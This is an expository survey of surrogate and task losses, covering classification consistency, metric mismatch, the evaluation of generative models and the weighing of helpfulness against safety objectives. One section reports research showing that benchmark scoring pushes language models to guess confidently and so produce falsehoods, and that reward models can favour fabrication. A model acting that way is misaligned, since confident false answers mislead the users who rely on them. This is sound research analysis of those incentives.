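In ordinary classification, the gaps vanish when some model in $H$ labels everything correctly, so an $H$-consistency bound implies the weaker property that Long and Servedio studied. This implication fails when a model may pass difficult cases to a human expert. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes two losses for that setting. One has $H$-consistency bounds, but minimising it can miss a perfect solution in $H$. The other finds such solutions but is not classically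 consistent.

### Smooth losses with a linear guarantee

Choosing between the hinge and logistic losses long seemed to require a trade-off between a tight bound on the task loss and fast optimisation. The hinge loss gives a bound on excess task loss that is linear in the excess surrogate loss, but its corner slows optimisation. Its error after $t$ steps is of order $1/\sqrt t$, compared with $1/t$ or better for smooth losses. The logistic loss is smooth, but its bound has a square root, so an excess surrogate loss of 0.02 only guarantees an excess task loss of at most 0.20. Zhong proves that all losses in a broad class of smooth losses have this square-root behaviour.

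Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, get around it by making the loss a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and attaching smooth curves at both ends. Built from the logistic loss, the result is

$$
\bar\phi(m) = \begin{cases} 2\log(1+e^{-1-m}) + 2 & m < -1\\ 1 - m + 2\log 2 & -1 \le m \le 1 \\ 2\log(1+e^{1-m}) & m > 1.\end{cases}
$$

The pieces meet with the same slope, −1, so there is no corner.

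To see why the straight part helps, take an input with a 51% chance of a positive label. Under the logistic loss, its best score is $\ln(0.51/0.49) \approx 0.04$, and a score just below zero raises the expected loss very little. With a straight line, even a slight imbalance moves the best score to 1 or beyond, so the wrong sign raises the expected surrogate loss by at least as much as it raises the expected error. Mohri and Zhong attribute the square root to "vanishing curvature" near the origin, which seems backwards. The logistic loss does curve at zero, and Bartlett and colleagues had already shown that flatter losses give better bounds.

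Their bound for two classes has $\Gamma(t) = t$ and covers complete families, where it amounts to a linear version of the classical inequality. They also report linear bounds for many classes and for structured outputs. In their experiments, the new loss beat cross-entropy (the log loss) by 2.6% on a set of small photographs with corrupted labels. On sequence tagging with a large vocabulary, training with it was 23 times faster than with structured support vector machines. The speedup comes from a sampling method that avoids a calculation over all pairs of tags, so it is separate from the guarantee.

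None of this removes the minimisability gap. The linear-core loss has a tighter bound relating the surrogate loss to the error rate, but minimising it over the linear family above can still give the wrong classifier.

### From one task loss to another

Teams often judge a system by several metrics, and a surrogate that is consistent with one may do little for the rest. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026) apply the same kind of analysis to pairs of metrics in *Beyond Surrogates*. They ask how bad a model can be on metric B when its excess loss on metric A is at most $\varepsilon$.

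These proofs mostly concern three metrics, which are accuracy, AUC and NDCG. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. AUC is the probability that a random relevant item ranks above a random irrelevant one. NDCG measures the quality of a whole ranking and gives more weight to the top positions. The highest possible accuracy does not guarantee a good AUC or NDCG. If two films have a 90% and a 60% chance of pleasing a viewer, a classifier that labels both "likely to please" is as accurate as possible, even if it ranks the 60% film first.

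Pu and colleagues claim that, in the other direction, a guarantee for ranking does imply one for accuracy. This looks doubtful as stated, because they define accuracy with a fixed threshold of 0.5. A model's scores could all be rescaled to lie between 0.6 and 0.9 without changing the ranking, and the model would then label everything positive. The result needs a threshold that adjusts to the scores. In their simulation, the models built to rank well had excess classification errors of 0.33 and 0.34, against 0.23 for the model built to classify.

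The asymmetry between AUC and NDCG is more convincing. Suppose 1 item in 1,001 is relevant and a system ranks it second. Its AUC is 0.999, but its NDCG is only about 0.63, because NDCG gives much more weight to the top position. Pu and colleagues show that, for long lists with few relevant items, the factor needed to bound NDCG loss by AUC loss grows in proportion to the length of the list. The factor needed to bound AUC loss by NDCG loss grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length.

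Pu and colleagues also trained recommenders on MovieLens-1M, a public set of film ratings. A model trained on pairs of films had a slightly higher AUC than one trained on whole lists (0.9212 against 0.9207), but a lower NDCG over the top ten (0.2349 against 0.2434). The differences are small and come from a single dataset. They say their theory explains why gains in offline AUC often vanish in live systems, but a loose worst-case bound shows only that gains can vanish, not that they often do.

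*On objective mismatch in molecular retrieval from tandem mass spectrometry* (2026) concerns systems that identify a molecule by choosing from a list of candidates. One metric rewards only an exact match, while others give credit for similar molecules. Optimising the wrong metric can hurt performance more when the evidence leaves more doubt about the right candidate and when the candidates differ more in their similarity to one another. With enough doubt, any single training loss can be suboptimal on at least one metric. The same conflict appears in the two-word tagging example, where the pair 11 is best for exact matches and 01 is best for the share of correct tags. These two answers can differ only because no pair has a probability above one half.

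Theorems about metrics or surrogates can't establish which of these losses is right, because every proof assumes a given task loss. The quadratic surrogate is consistent with whatever loss its designer chooses, sensible or not. Under the simplified word-overlap score, the aspirin warning without its "not" has a task loss of 0. A model that always wrote it that way would have zero excess risk on that sentence, and the proof that training had succeeded would be correct even though the model had reversed the warning.

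## Counterexamples and scoring arguments for generative models

A consistency proof needs a task loss, and there is no obvious one for a model that generates pictures or prose. A digit classifier is wrong when it reads a 7 as a 1. But millions of different pictures would satisfy a request for a picture of a bedroom, and the training data contain no correct answer to compare with the model's picture. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, call this a key reason why the theory of generation lags behind the theory of prediction.

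Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) study about the least demanding loss imaginable. An opponent secretly picks a set of valid items, such as the sentences of a language, and reveals them one at a time. After each one, the generator must produce an item. Its loss is 1 if that item is invalid or the opponent has already shown it, and 0 otherwise. The generator is never told its loss. They proved that, for any countable collection of possible languages, some generator eventually stops making mistakes.

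A generator can meet this standard and still be of very little use. A generator of English that produced only "one sheep", "two sheep", "three sheep" and so on, skipping any that had already appeared, would have zero loss. The standard requires outputs to be valid and new, but not varied, and further theoretical work that Li and colleagues cite finds a trade-off between avoiding invalid outputs and covering the whole range of valid ones.

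### Three divergences and one Gaussian

A generative model has no single correct output, so developers usually compare whole distributions, most often by log-likelihood or, equivalently, the KL divergence. In *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed how much the choice of measure matters. If the model family contains the true distribution and the data are unlimited, most training criteria lead to the same model. Real models never fit exactly, so they trained a single isotropic Gaussian on data from a mixture of several Gaussians, which it could not match.

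Minimising the KL divergence gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the data and a lot of empty space as well. Two other measures gave a Gaussian that sat on one cluster and ignored the rest. One was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar pairs of points are within and between the two distributions. The other was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from an equal blend $m$ of the two:

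$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q).$$

A one-dimensional version shows why. Half the data lie around −10 and half around +10, each half with a standard deviation of 1. We compare two candidate models, with scores in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Model | KL divergence | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|
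| Wide: mean 0, standard deviation 10.05 | 1.6 | 0.40 |
| Narrow: mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 99.3 | 0.22 |

The narrow model gives almost no probability to half of the data. The KL divergence has no upper limit on the penalty for this, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so its penalty is small. However, about 71% of the wide model's samples land more than three units from both centres, where only 0.3% of the data lie.

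Either fit can be appropriate, depending on the task. Theis and colleagues point out that compression needs a model that gives reasonable probability to every image that might turn up, while filling a hole in a photograph may need only one plausible patch.

### Good pictures with a bad likelihood, and the reverse

A program that stores the training images and returns one at random, with noise too faint to see, produces convincing pictures but has a very low log-likelihood on new images. Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a new image differs by 0.1 in every value from the nearest stored one. The log-likelihood is about −46 nats per value, while a model that treats all colours as equally likely gets 0.

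Researchers often try to expose such copying by printing each sample next to its nearest training image. Theis and colleagues show that this catches only the most obvious cases. They cropped images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that moving the crop by two pixels could change which training image was nearest, so a model that stored slightly shifted copies would pass the check.

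The reverse case is more surprising. Let $p$ now be an excellent model, let $q$ be white noise, and build a model that draws from $p$ 1% of the time and from $q$ the other 99%. Its samples are almost all rubbish, but for every image

$$\log\big[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)\big] \;\ge\; \log p(x) - \log 100,$$

and $\log 100$ is only about 4.61 nats. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the cost is at most 0.0015 nats per value, while the log-likelihoods of different models on such images can differ by thousands of nats. If $q$ is the program that returns stored images instead of noise, the same 4.61 nats pay for samples that look real 99% of the time.

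If a share $\delta$ of a model's samples is of a kind that never occurs in the data, the KL divergence from the data to the model is at least $-\ln(1-\delta)$. This bound fits the earlier account of calibration functions. At a divergence of zero the samples are perfect, so likelihood is in that sense a consistent surrogate for sample quality. But to guarantee at most 1% bad samples this way, the divergence for a whole image must be no more than 0.01 nats, or about 0.000003 per value. Nobody can check whether a model of photographs has reached that level, because the divergence includes the average of $\log p(x)$ under the true distribution, which is unknown.

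Like the aspirin sentence, the mixture shows that a gap is possible, not how common it is. Ordinary training would tend to remove the noise, since dropping it raises the log-likelihood by up to 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with better likelihoods also produced image patches that fooled human observers more often. They object that the patches were small and that all the models minimised the KL divergence, so the correlation might not hold for larger images or other training objectives. That is fair, but a developer choosing between two ordinary models would want more measurements like Gerhard's rather than more constructed examples like the mixture.

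Another failure of likelihood comes from the way computers store images. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many models spread a probability density over the continuous range. Such a model can put a narrow spike on each whole number. Halving the width of the spikes doubles the density there and adds ln 2 per value, or about 2,129 nats for a 32 by 32 colour image, without improving any picture. Narrowing the spikes further raises the score without limit, even on test data. Adding uniform noise between 0 and 1 to every value before training and testing fixes this flaw completely, which is unusual for a flaw in a proxy measure. Theis and colleagues show that the resulting score can't exceed the log-likelihood of a discrete model of the original pixels, which is never above zero.

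### Why bad samples may not matter

It would be easy to conclude that likelihood is simply a bad objective. Theis and colleagues disagree, and use the same mixture to make the point. Suppose someone gives the model a real photograph and asks for its label $y$, or for a missing patch. The prediction combines the two components,

$$\alpha\,p(y\mid x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(y\mid x),$$

with a weight that depends on how well each explains the photograph:

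$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 99\,q(x)/p(x)}.$$

If the good component gives the photograph a log-likelihood 20 nats higher than the noise does, $\alpha$ is 0.9999998. For real images the difference would usually be far larger. A model whose samples are worthless 99% of the time can therefore label and repair photographs just as well as the excellent model inside it. Whether the bad samples matter depends on the model's intended use.

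### A score that the true distribution loses

Some models have no computable likelihood, so for years researchers estimated it with Parzen windows. They drew samples from the model, typically 10,000, placed a small Gaussian around each, and computed the likelihood of test images under the resulting mixture. Theis and colleagues found that even for 6-by-6-pixel patches, no feasible number of samples brings the estimate near the true value.

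This estimate is far off, and it also fails to rank models correctly. The scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were as follows.

| Source of the samples | Parzen estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 |
| Deep belief network | 138 |
| Generative moment matching network | 147 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 |
| Diffusion model | 220 |
| Generative adversarial network | 225 |
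| Real training images | 243 |
| Moment matching network with autoencoder | 282 |
| k-means | 313 |

The method with the best Parzen score in the comparison hardly counts as a model, because it only returns stored pictures at random. Theis and colleagues made the pictures by using k-means, a simple clustering method, to reduce the training digits to 10,000 averages. The Parzen score measures how close a method's samples lie to the test digits, and an average digit lies closer to a typical test digit than another person's handwriting does. The method's true log-likelihood is minus infinity, because it gives no probability to anything except its 10,000 pictures.

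This counterexample is more damaging than the mixture. The true distribution always achieves the best possible KL divergence, although a near-optimal score may reveal little about a model. The Parzen score ranks a clustering trick above real data, so a developer who optimised it perfectly would move away from the data. One table is enough to establish this, without evidence of how often it happens.

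### A second network as the task loss

Because log-likelihood can't express a preference for one kind of picture over another, Huang and colleagues propose to take the task loss from the second network of a generative adversarial network (GAN), the *discriminator*. They define a *parametric adversarial divergence* as

$$\mathrm{Div}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = \sup_{\phi\in\Phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p,\;x'\sim q_\theta}\Big[\Delta\big(f_\phi(x),\,f_\phi(x')\big)\Big].$$

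Here $f_\phi$ is the discriminator, $\Phi$ is the set of parameters it may take, and $\Delta$ turns its outputs on a real item $x$ and a generated item $x'$ into a score. The supremum is the highest score any allowed discriminator can reach. For example, $\Delta$ may be the difference $f_\phi(x) - f_\phi(x')$, with a limit on how steeply $f_\phi$ can change. If $f$ may be any function within that limit, the result is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The KL and Jensen-Shannon divergences also have this form, with other choices of $\Delta$ and with $f$ not restricted to a network.

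Many researchers regarded a discriminator network as a makeshift substitute for an unrestricted discriminator. Huang and colleagues argue that the restriction is an advantage, because it lets the designer influence which differences between the model and the data count. For example, a discriminator that can only compute $wx$ detects only differences in means. In the one-dimensional example, a model that always returns 0 has the same mean as the data, so its divergence is zero although it never produces a realistic value. A convolutional discriminator looks for local patterns wherever they occur in an image, which can lead it to prefer bent digits over blurred ones.

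To show this, Huang and colleagues trained a very simple generator, a set of 100 adjustable pictures, on handwritten digits. With a linear discriminator, every picture turned into the average of the training set. A fully connected network mostly gave blurred or unreadable digits, and a convolutional one gave sharp digits that were readable in most cases. (They also report that GANs did better than a model trained on a likelihood bound at drawing large digits and at drawing digits with a fixed sum.)

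Their other argument is about how much data it takes to estimate a divergence to within $\varepsilon$. The table leaves out constants. In it, $d$ is the number of values in an image and $m$ is the number of parameters in the discriminator.

| Divergence | Samples needed | Where a designer can enter criteria |
|---|---|---|
| KL, if the model's density is computable | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Not directly |
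| MMD | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | The similarity function |
| Wasserstein, unrestricted | $1/\varepsilon^{d+1}$ | The distance between two images |
| Parametric adversarial | $m/\varepsilon^2$ | The discriminator's architecture |

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a small colour image, the bound on the number of samples is $10^{3073}$ for the unrestricted Wasserstein distance and $10^8$ for a discriminator with a million parameters.

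These sample requirements are upper bounds, and Huang and colleagues warn against relying on them. When they trained a generator on the unrestricted Wasserstein distance, it failed on CIFAR-10 but produced decent, if blurry, handwritten digits, which the bound gave little reason to expect. A low requirement can also mean that the objective is insensitive. MMD needs few samples in any dimension, but with common similarity functions its value for two different Gaussians can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows, even though their KL divergence stays the same. The linear discriminator also needs few samples, because it misses nearly all differences between distributions.

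In practice nobody computes the supremum, because finding the best discriminator is a hard non-convex problem. Training instead alternates between the two networks, so the generator optimises an approximation that keeps changing. This process can be unstable. Generators also tend to drop modes, producing a few kinds of picture well and leaving out the rest, as the narrow Gaussian did. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite evidence that the Wasserstein version is less prone to them.

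Another difficulty with calling this a task loss is that a designer who picks a convolutional discriminator is choosing some criteria for judging the generator but can't list them. Comparing two finished generators would also require training a discriminator to its optimum for each. Researchers mostly used fixed scores such as FID to compare GANs instead.

### What image generators minimise now

For several years, GANs produced the most realistic artificial photographs, especially of faces. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol at OpenAI reported better results than GANs on standard image benchmarks using diffusion models, which developed from the model that scored 220 in the Parzen table. A developer trains a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and minimising the squared error in a network's predictions of that noise. The trained model generates an image by starting from pure noise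 and removing it in many small steps.

Most image generators whose developers have described the training now use this loss or a closely related one called flow matching, usually on a compressed version of the image. Some instead predict an image piece by piece with a log-likelihood loss, as language models do with words. Discriminators are still used to help reduce the number of steps a finished diffusion model needs, and often to help train the network that compresses the images.

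The loss that prevailed, the squared error used in diffusion models, is thus closer to maximum likelihood than to what Huang and colleagues proposed. With one particular weighting of the noise levels, it is a bound on the log-likelihood, though developers often choose other weightings because the pictures look better. Huang and colleagues had partly blamed the blurry output of earlier likelihood-based models on a pixel-by-pixel squared error. This explanation was reasonable for a model that has to produce the whole picture at once and averages several possible ones. A diffusion model also uses a squared error, but it forms a picture gradually, so no single step has to determine the whole result.

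### Facts that occur once

Language models can similarly hedge or commit to an answer, but factual questions have a right answer and therefore an obvious task loss. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that both the training objective and the usual task loss favour confident falsehoods. They published a peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in 2026.

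Their first argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text by maximising log-likelihood. It assumes training text without a single error. Imagine a classifier that must sort statements into valid and invalid, when half are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

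$$\text{rate of false output} \;\ge\; 2\times(\text{classification error}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at that threshold. Calibrated probabilities match frequencies, as when it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Maximising log-likelihood pushes $\delta$ towards zero.

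Birthdays follow no pattern, so a classifier can't recognise a true one that it hasn't seen, and there are 364 false dates for every true one. In a simplified setting, the false-output rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite a later empirical study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports this.

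This result does not apply to every model. One that always answers "I don't know" says nothing false, but it is useless as a predictor of text. OpenAI's own summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain.

The meaning of "false" in such theorems is also open to question. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, an earlier version of the theory, a fact is whatever the document distribution contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it stated something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement were true. The 2025 paper avoids this by letting the set of errors be arbitrary, but it assumes that someone has already specified that set.

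### Why guessing never loses

Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthdays, a model that always guesses scores about 3 points and makes about 997 false statements, while a model that always answers "I don't know" scores 0.

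Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points. A model that is right with probability $c$ expects $c - L(1-c)$ points from answering, which is above zero only if

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score of an answer with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3, as in the journal version. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale on which "I don't know" may score 3 or 4, below the 5 or 6 for a fair answer with factual errors.

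In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns below show scores calculated by applying penalties to the models' percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 | −46.4 |
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 | −209.8 |

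In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered more than three quarters of the questions incorrectly. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the ordinary test therefore came from declining to answer some questions rather than from being less able to answer correctly.

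Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question. They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using a simple method to reduce false answers in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the method cut errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Grok 4 falling from 49% to 36%. With a stated penalty of 1, the method raised all four scores.

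The experiment supports using penalties more strongly than it supports stating them in the prompt. With a penalty of 1 that the prompt did not mention, the technique also raised every score, including Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. Stating the penalty did help Grok 4 without the technique, raising its score to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues also report that the technique helps when the stated penalty is zero, but for that test they used a different procedure, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains.

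The models also did not follow the stated rule very well. They nearly always abstained more as the threshold rose, but with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the technique, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question. Abstaining more often is a different skill from abstaining at the right threshold, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a paper on stated scoring rules in open language models, is named for this distinction.

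*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the guessing argument and extends it to reward models. If a reward model scores confident, detailed answers above accurate ones, training on it will favour fabrication, however benchmarks are scored.

The guessing argument is more general than a counterexample such as the noise mixture, because it applies to every question on which a model is unsure. But it describes the best strategy for a test-taker, and a benchmark score is usually not the loss that training minimises. Benchmarks therefore have to influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and model versions partly by benchmark scores. It remains unclear how much of the guessing in current models arises this way, and the experiment on four models doesn't measure it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini despite its lower accuracy on SimpleQA, so at least one developer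 was willing to accept a lower headline score.

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked at OpenAI, acknowledge limits to their proposal. Users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like real use. Marking answers as right, wrong or absent also leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess 1912". Someone still has to choose $L$, because the score is a weighted sum of right and wrong answers, and a weight that suits a question about an acronym would be dangerous for one about the load limit of a lift.

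## The mathematics of combining several criteria into one objective

A benchmark's penalty for a wrong answer determines how many right answers make up for it. Anyone who combines several scores into one objective must similarly choose how much of a gain in one score makes up for a loss in another, unless the scores all measure the same thing.

A developer may need to combine a score for how helpful an answer is with a score for how safe it is, or to combine five judges' scores for helpfulness alone. Combining the judges' scores is a statistical problem, because the judges would agree if their measurements were perfect. Even with perfect measurements, a helpful answer could still be unsafe, so combining helpfulness with safety requires a decision about what matters.

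### The Pareto front and the weighted sum

Suppose a developer has to choose between three models with these average scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum with weights of ½ | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Moving from any of these models to another improves one score and worsens the other, so all three are on the Pareto front. Maximising the minimum or the product of the two scores selects B, but maximising a weighted sum never does. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, A scores $0.2+0.7w$, which is more than B's 0.5 whenever $w$ is above 3/7. C scores $0.9-0.7w$, which is more than 0.5 whenever $w$ is below 4/7. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions.

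On a chart with helpfulness on one axis and safety on the other, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Maximising the sum means moving this line outwards, without changing its slope, to the last model it touches. B lies below the line from A to C, which passes through (0.55, 0.55), so the moving line always passes B before it reaches at least one of the other two.

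The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that if the front bulges outwards, towards better scores, varying the weights can reach every point on it except those where the rate of trade-off is unlimited, but if the front curves inwards, weighted sums reach only the extremes. One of its examples is a rectangular field that should have a large area and a short fence. Squares are the Pareto-optimal shapes, because no other rectangle encloses the same area with less fence. With equal weights, a square of side $x$ has the loss $\tfrac12(4x) - \tfrac12x^2$. This loss is highest for the 2-by-2 square, where the two criteria balance, and falls without limit as the field grows beyond that size.

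Pareto-optimal points that no weighted sum can reach are common. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) considers candidates scattered at random over a square. A million such candidates include about 14 Pareto-optimal points on average. With many candidates, weighted sums can reach only between half and five sixths of the Pareto-optimal points, and in simulations they reached about 70%.

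Whether this matters depends on whether the developer cares about each answer or only about the average scores. A developer could answer half of all prompts with A and half with C. That mixture averages 0.55 on both criteria, so it beats B. Mixing fills in the inward curves of any front, so the weighted sum misses nothing if only the averages matter. But each user would get an answer from a model that is either rather unsafe or rather unhelpful. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable therefore has a reason to prefer B.

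Even on a front that bulges outwards, weights can be hard to use. *SURF* (2026) gives conditions under which sweeping the weights reaches the entire front. The points may still be very unevenly spaced, as *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) found on a convex front. For example, on the nearly straight front $h^{1.1}+s^{1.1}=1$, where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, equal weights select (0.53, 0.53). Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.6 selects (0.99, 0.02), almost at the end of the front.

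### Units and rates of exchange

A weighted sum sets how much of one criterion offsets a given amount of another. If a translation system's objective is its quality score minus twice its response time in seconds, each extra second offsets two points of quality. If someone later records the time in milliseconds and forgets to change the weight, each extra millisecond offsets two points, and the highest-scoring system is one that responds immediately with a useless translation.

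TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization*, an online textbook chapter, notes that weighted sums generally need comparable units and recommends normalising the criteria. This is sensible, but it can hide the exchange rate between the criteria. A common method rescales each criterion so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. Suppose system P has a quality of 80 and takes 2 seconds, and system Q has a quality of 70 and takes 1 second. After rescaling, each has a total of 1. Now add a system with a quality of 75 that takes 11 seconds, which is worse than P in both respects. The range of times becomes ten times as wide, which raises P's total to 1.9, leaves Q's at 1, and so breaks the tie in P's favour.

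Reward models trained on comparisons share a unit, because a given difference in score always means the same probability that raters prefer the higher-scoring option. But the more raters agree on a criterion, the larger its score differences are. If they agree more about safety than about helpfulness, equal weights will give safety more influence, which may not be what anyone intended.

A weighted sum also keeps the rate of exchange between criteria constant, whatever their current levels. It suits a final task in which a gain on one criterion can make up for any loss on another, such as minimising the total cost of electricity and hardware. In medical advice, a very clear explanation doesn't make up for a fatal dose, so a weighted sum is unsuitable.

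### The minimum, the product and strict rankings

Maximising the minimum score means that only the worst criterion counts. With suitable weights, this type of rule, which the textbook calls the weighted Chebyshev distance, can reach every point on any front. But it can rate two models equally when one is better. A model with scores of 0.5 and 0.9 has the same minimum as B, although it matches B on one criterion and is much better on the other. The usual remedy is to add a tiny multiple of the ordinary sum. The minimum suits a task that fails if any part of it fails. It needs comparable scales as much as the weighted sum does, because otherwise "worst" has no meaning.

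The product of the scores penalises imbalance more than an equally weighted sum does, but less than the minimum does. Its logarithm is the sum of the logarithms of the scores, so it trades off proportional changes. For model A, a gain of 0.01 in safety is a gain of 5%, which offsets a loss of about 0.045 in helpfulness. A balanced model that scores $b$ on both criteria beats A and C if $b$ is above 0.55 under equal weights, about 0.42 under the product, and 0.2 under the minimum.

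Changing the unit of a criterion multiplies every product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same, but moving the zero point can change the ranking. If the developer adds 1 to every score, A and C get $1.9\times1.2=2.28$ and B gets $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, so B now loses. Using the product therefore assumes that a score of zero means worthless. Harrington's desirability functions, which come from industrial quality control, are meant to ensure this by first converting each measurement to a scale from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (fully satisfactory). They can also express diminishing returns, as in the textbook's example of buying a car, where more speed adds little above about 180 km/h.

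A *lexicographic* rule compares models on the most important criterion and uses the second only to break ties. It assumes that no gain on the second criterion, however large, is worth any loss on the first. When scores are measured to several decimal places, exact ties are rare, so the second criterion rarely affects the choice. Treating small differences as ties can make the comparisons form a cycle. Suppose differences in safety below 0.1 count as ties, and three models have safety and helpfulness scores of (0.66, 0.1), (0.58, 0.5) and (0.50, 0.9). The second beats the first on helpfulness, and the third beats the second on helpfulness, but the first beats the third on safety, so no model is best.

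### Constraints and weights that adjust themselves

Developers who care most about safety often set a minimum level for it and maximise helpfulness among the models that reach it. With a minimum of 0.4, this selects B. According to the textbook, moving such limits step by step is easier to control than varying weights, but the number of problems to solve grows quickly with the number of criteria. With five criteria and ten possible limits on each of four of them, there are 10,000 problems.

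A neural network can't simply discard the settings that break a limit, so training usually turns the constraint back into a sum. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, write it as

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\mu\ge0}\; v_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\big(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model, $v_0$ is the average of the main criterion, $v_i$ is the average of another criterion and $\theta_i$ is its required minimum. The weights $\mu_i$ are *Lagrange multipliers*, which the algorithm sets automatically by alternating between two steps. It first changes the model to increase the current weighted sum. Then it raises $\mu_i$ if criterion $i$ is below its minimum, or lowers it (but never below zero) if the criterion is above. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots the multiplier for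 a language model with a limit on harm. The multiplier rose while the model exceeded the limit and fell once the model was within it.

The final value of the multiplier $\mu$ is the rate at which helpfulness falls as the required safety rises. On the curved front $h^2+s^2=1$, a minimum safety of 0.8 leaves a helpfulness of 0.6. A weighted sum reaches the same point if safety has $0.8/0.6\approx1.33$ times the weight of helpfulness, which is also the final value of $\mu$. With a minimum of 0.95, the multiplier is about 3, so each further small gain in safety reduces helpfulness by about three times that amount.

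For any fixed multiplier, though, the objective is still a weighted sum, so it still can't select B. With a minimum safety of 0.4, a learner that can only switch between the three models will pick A while $\mu$ is below 1. A is not safe enough, so $\mu$ rises above 1 and the learner switches to C. C is safer than required, so $\mu$ falls and the cycle repeats. Over time, the learner uses A about 71% of the time and C about 29%, which gives an average safety of exactly 0.4 and an average helpfulness of 0.7. This agrees with a result mentioned by Moskovitz and colleagues that, when the problem is convex, such methods provably converge in the average over all training steps, but the last model is not guaranteed to converge. Adjusting a network's parameters directly also generally makes the problem non-convex.

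The constraint also applies only to averages. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human feedback, maximises the average helpfulness reward while keeping the average harm score below a limit. A model could meet that limit with many harmless answers and a few very harmful ones. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods with stronger requirements, including one that requires a high-confidence safety guarantee and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

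A constraint suits a final task with a real threshold, such as a legal limit on emissions, where missing the threshold is unacceptable and doing better than it brings no further benefit. If the task has no such threshold, the developer has to invent one. The 2025 paper on primal-dual training reports that a looser limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, and sets the limit at 1.495 to get a good trade-off. The limit therefore seems to act as a weight, since it sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) combines weights and constraints, using fixed weights for preferences and multipliers for hard requirements.

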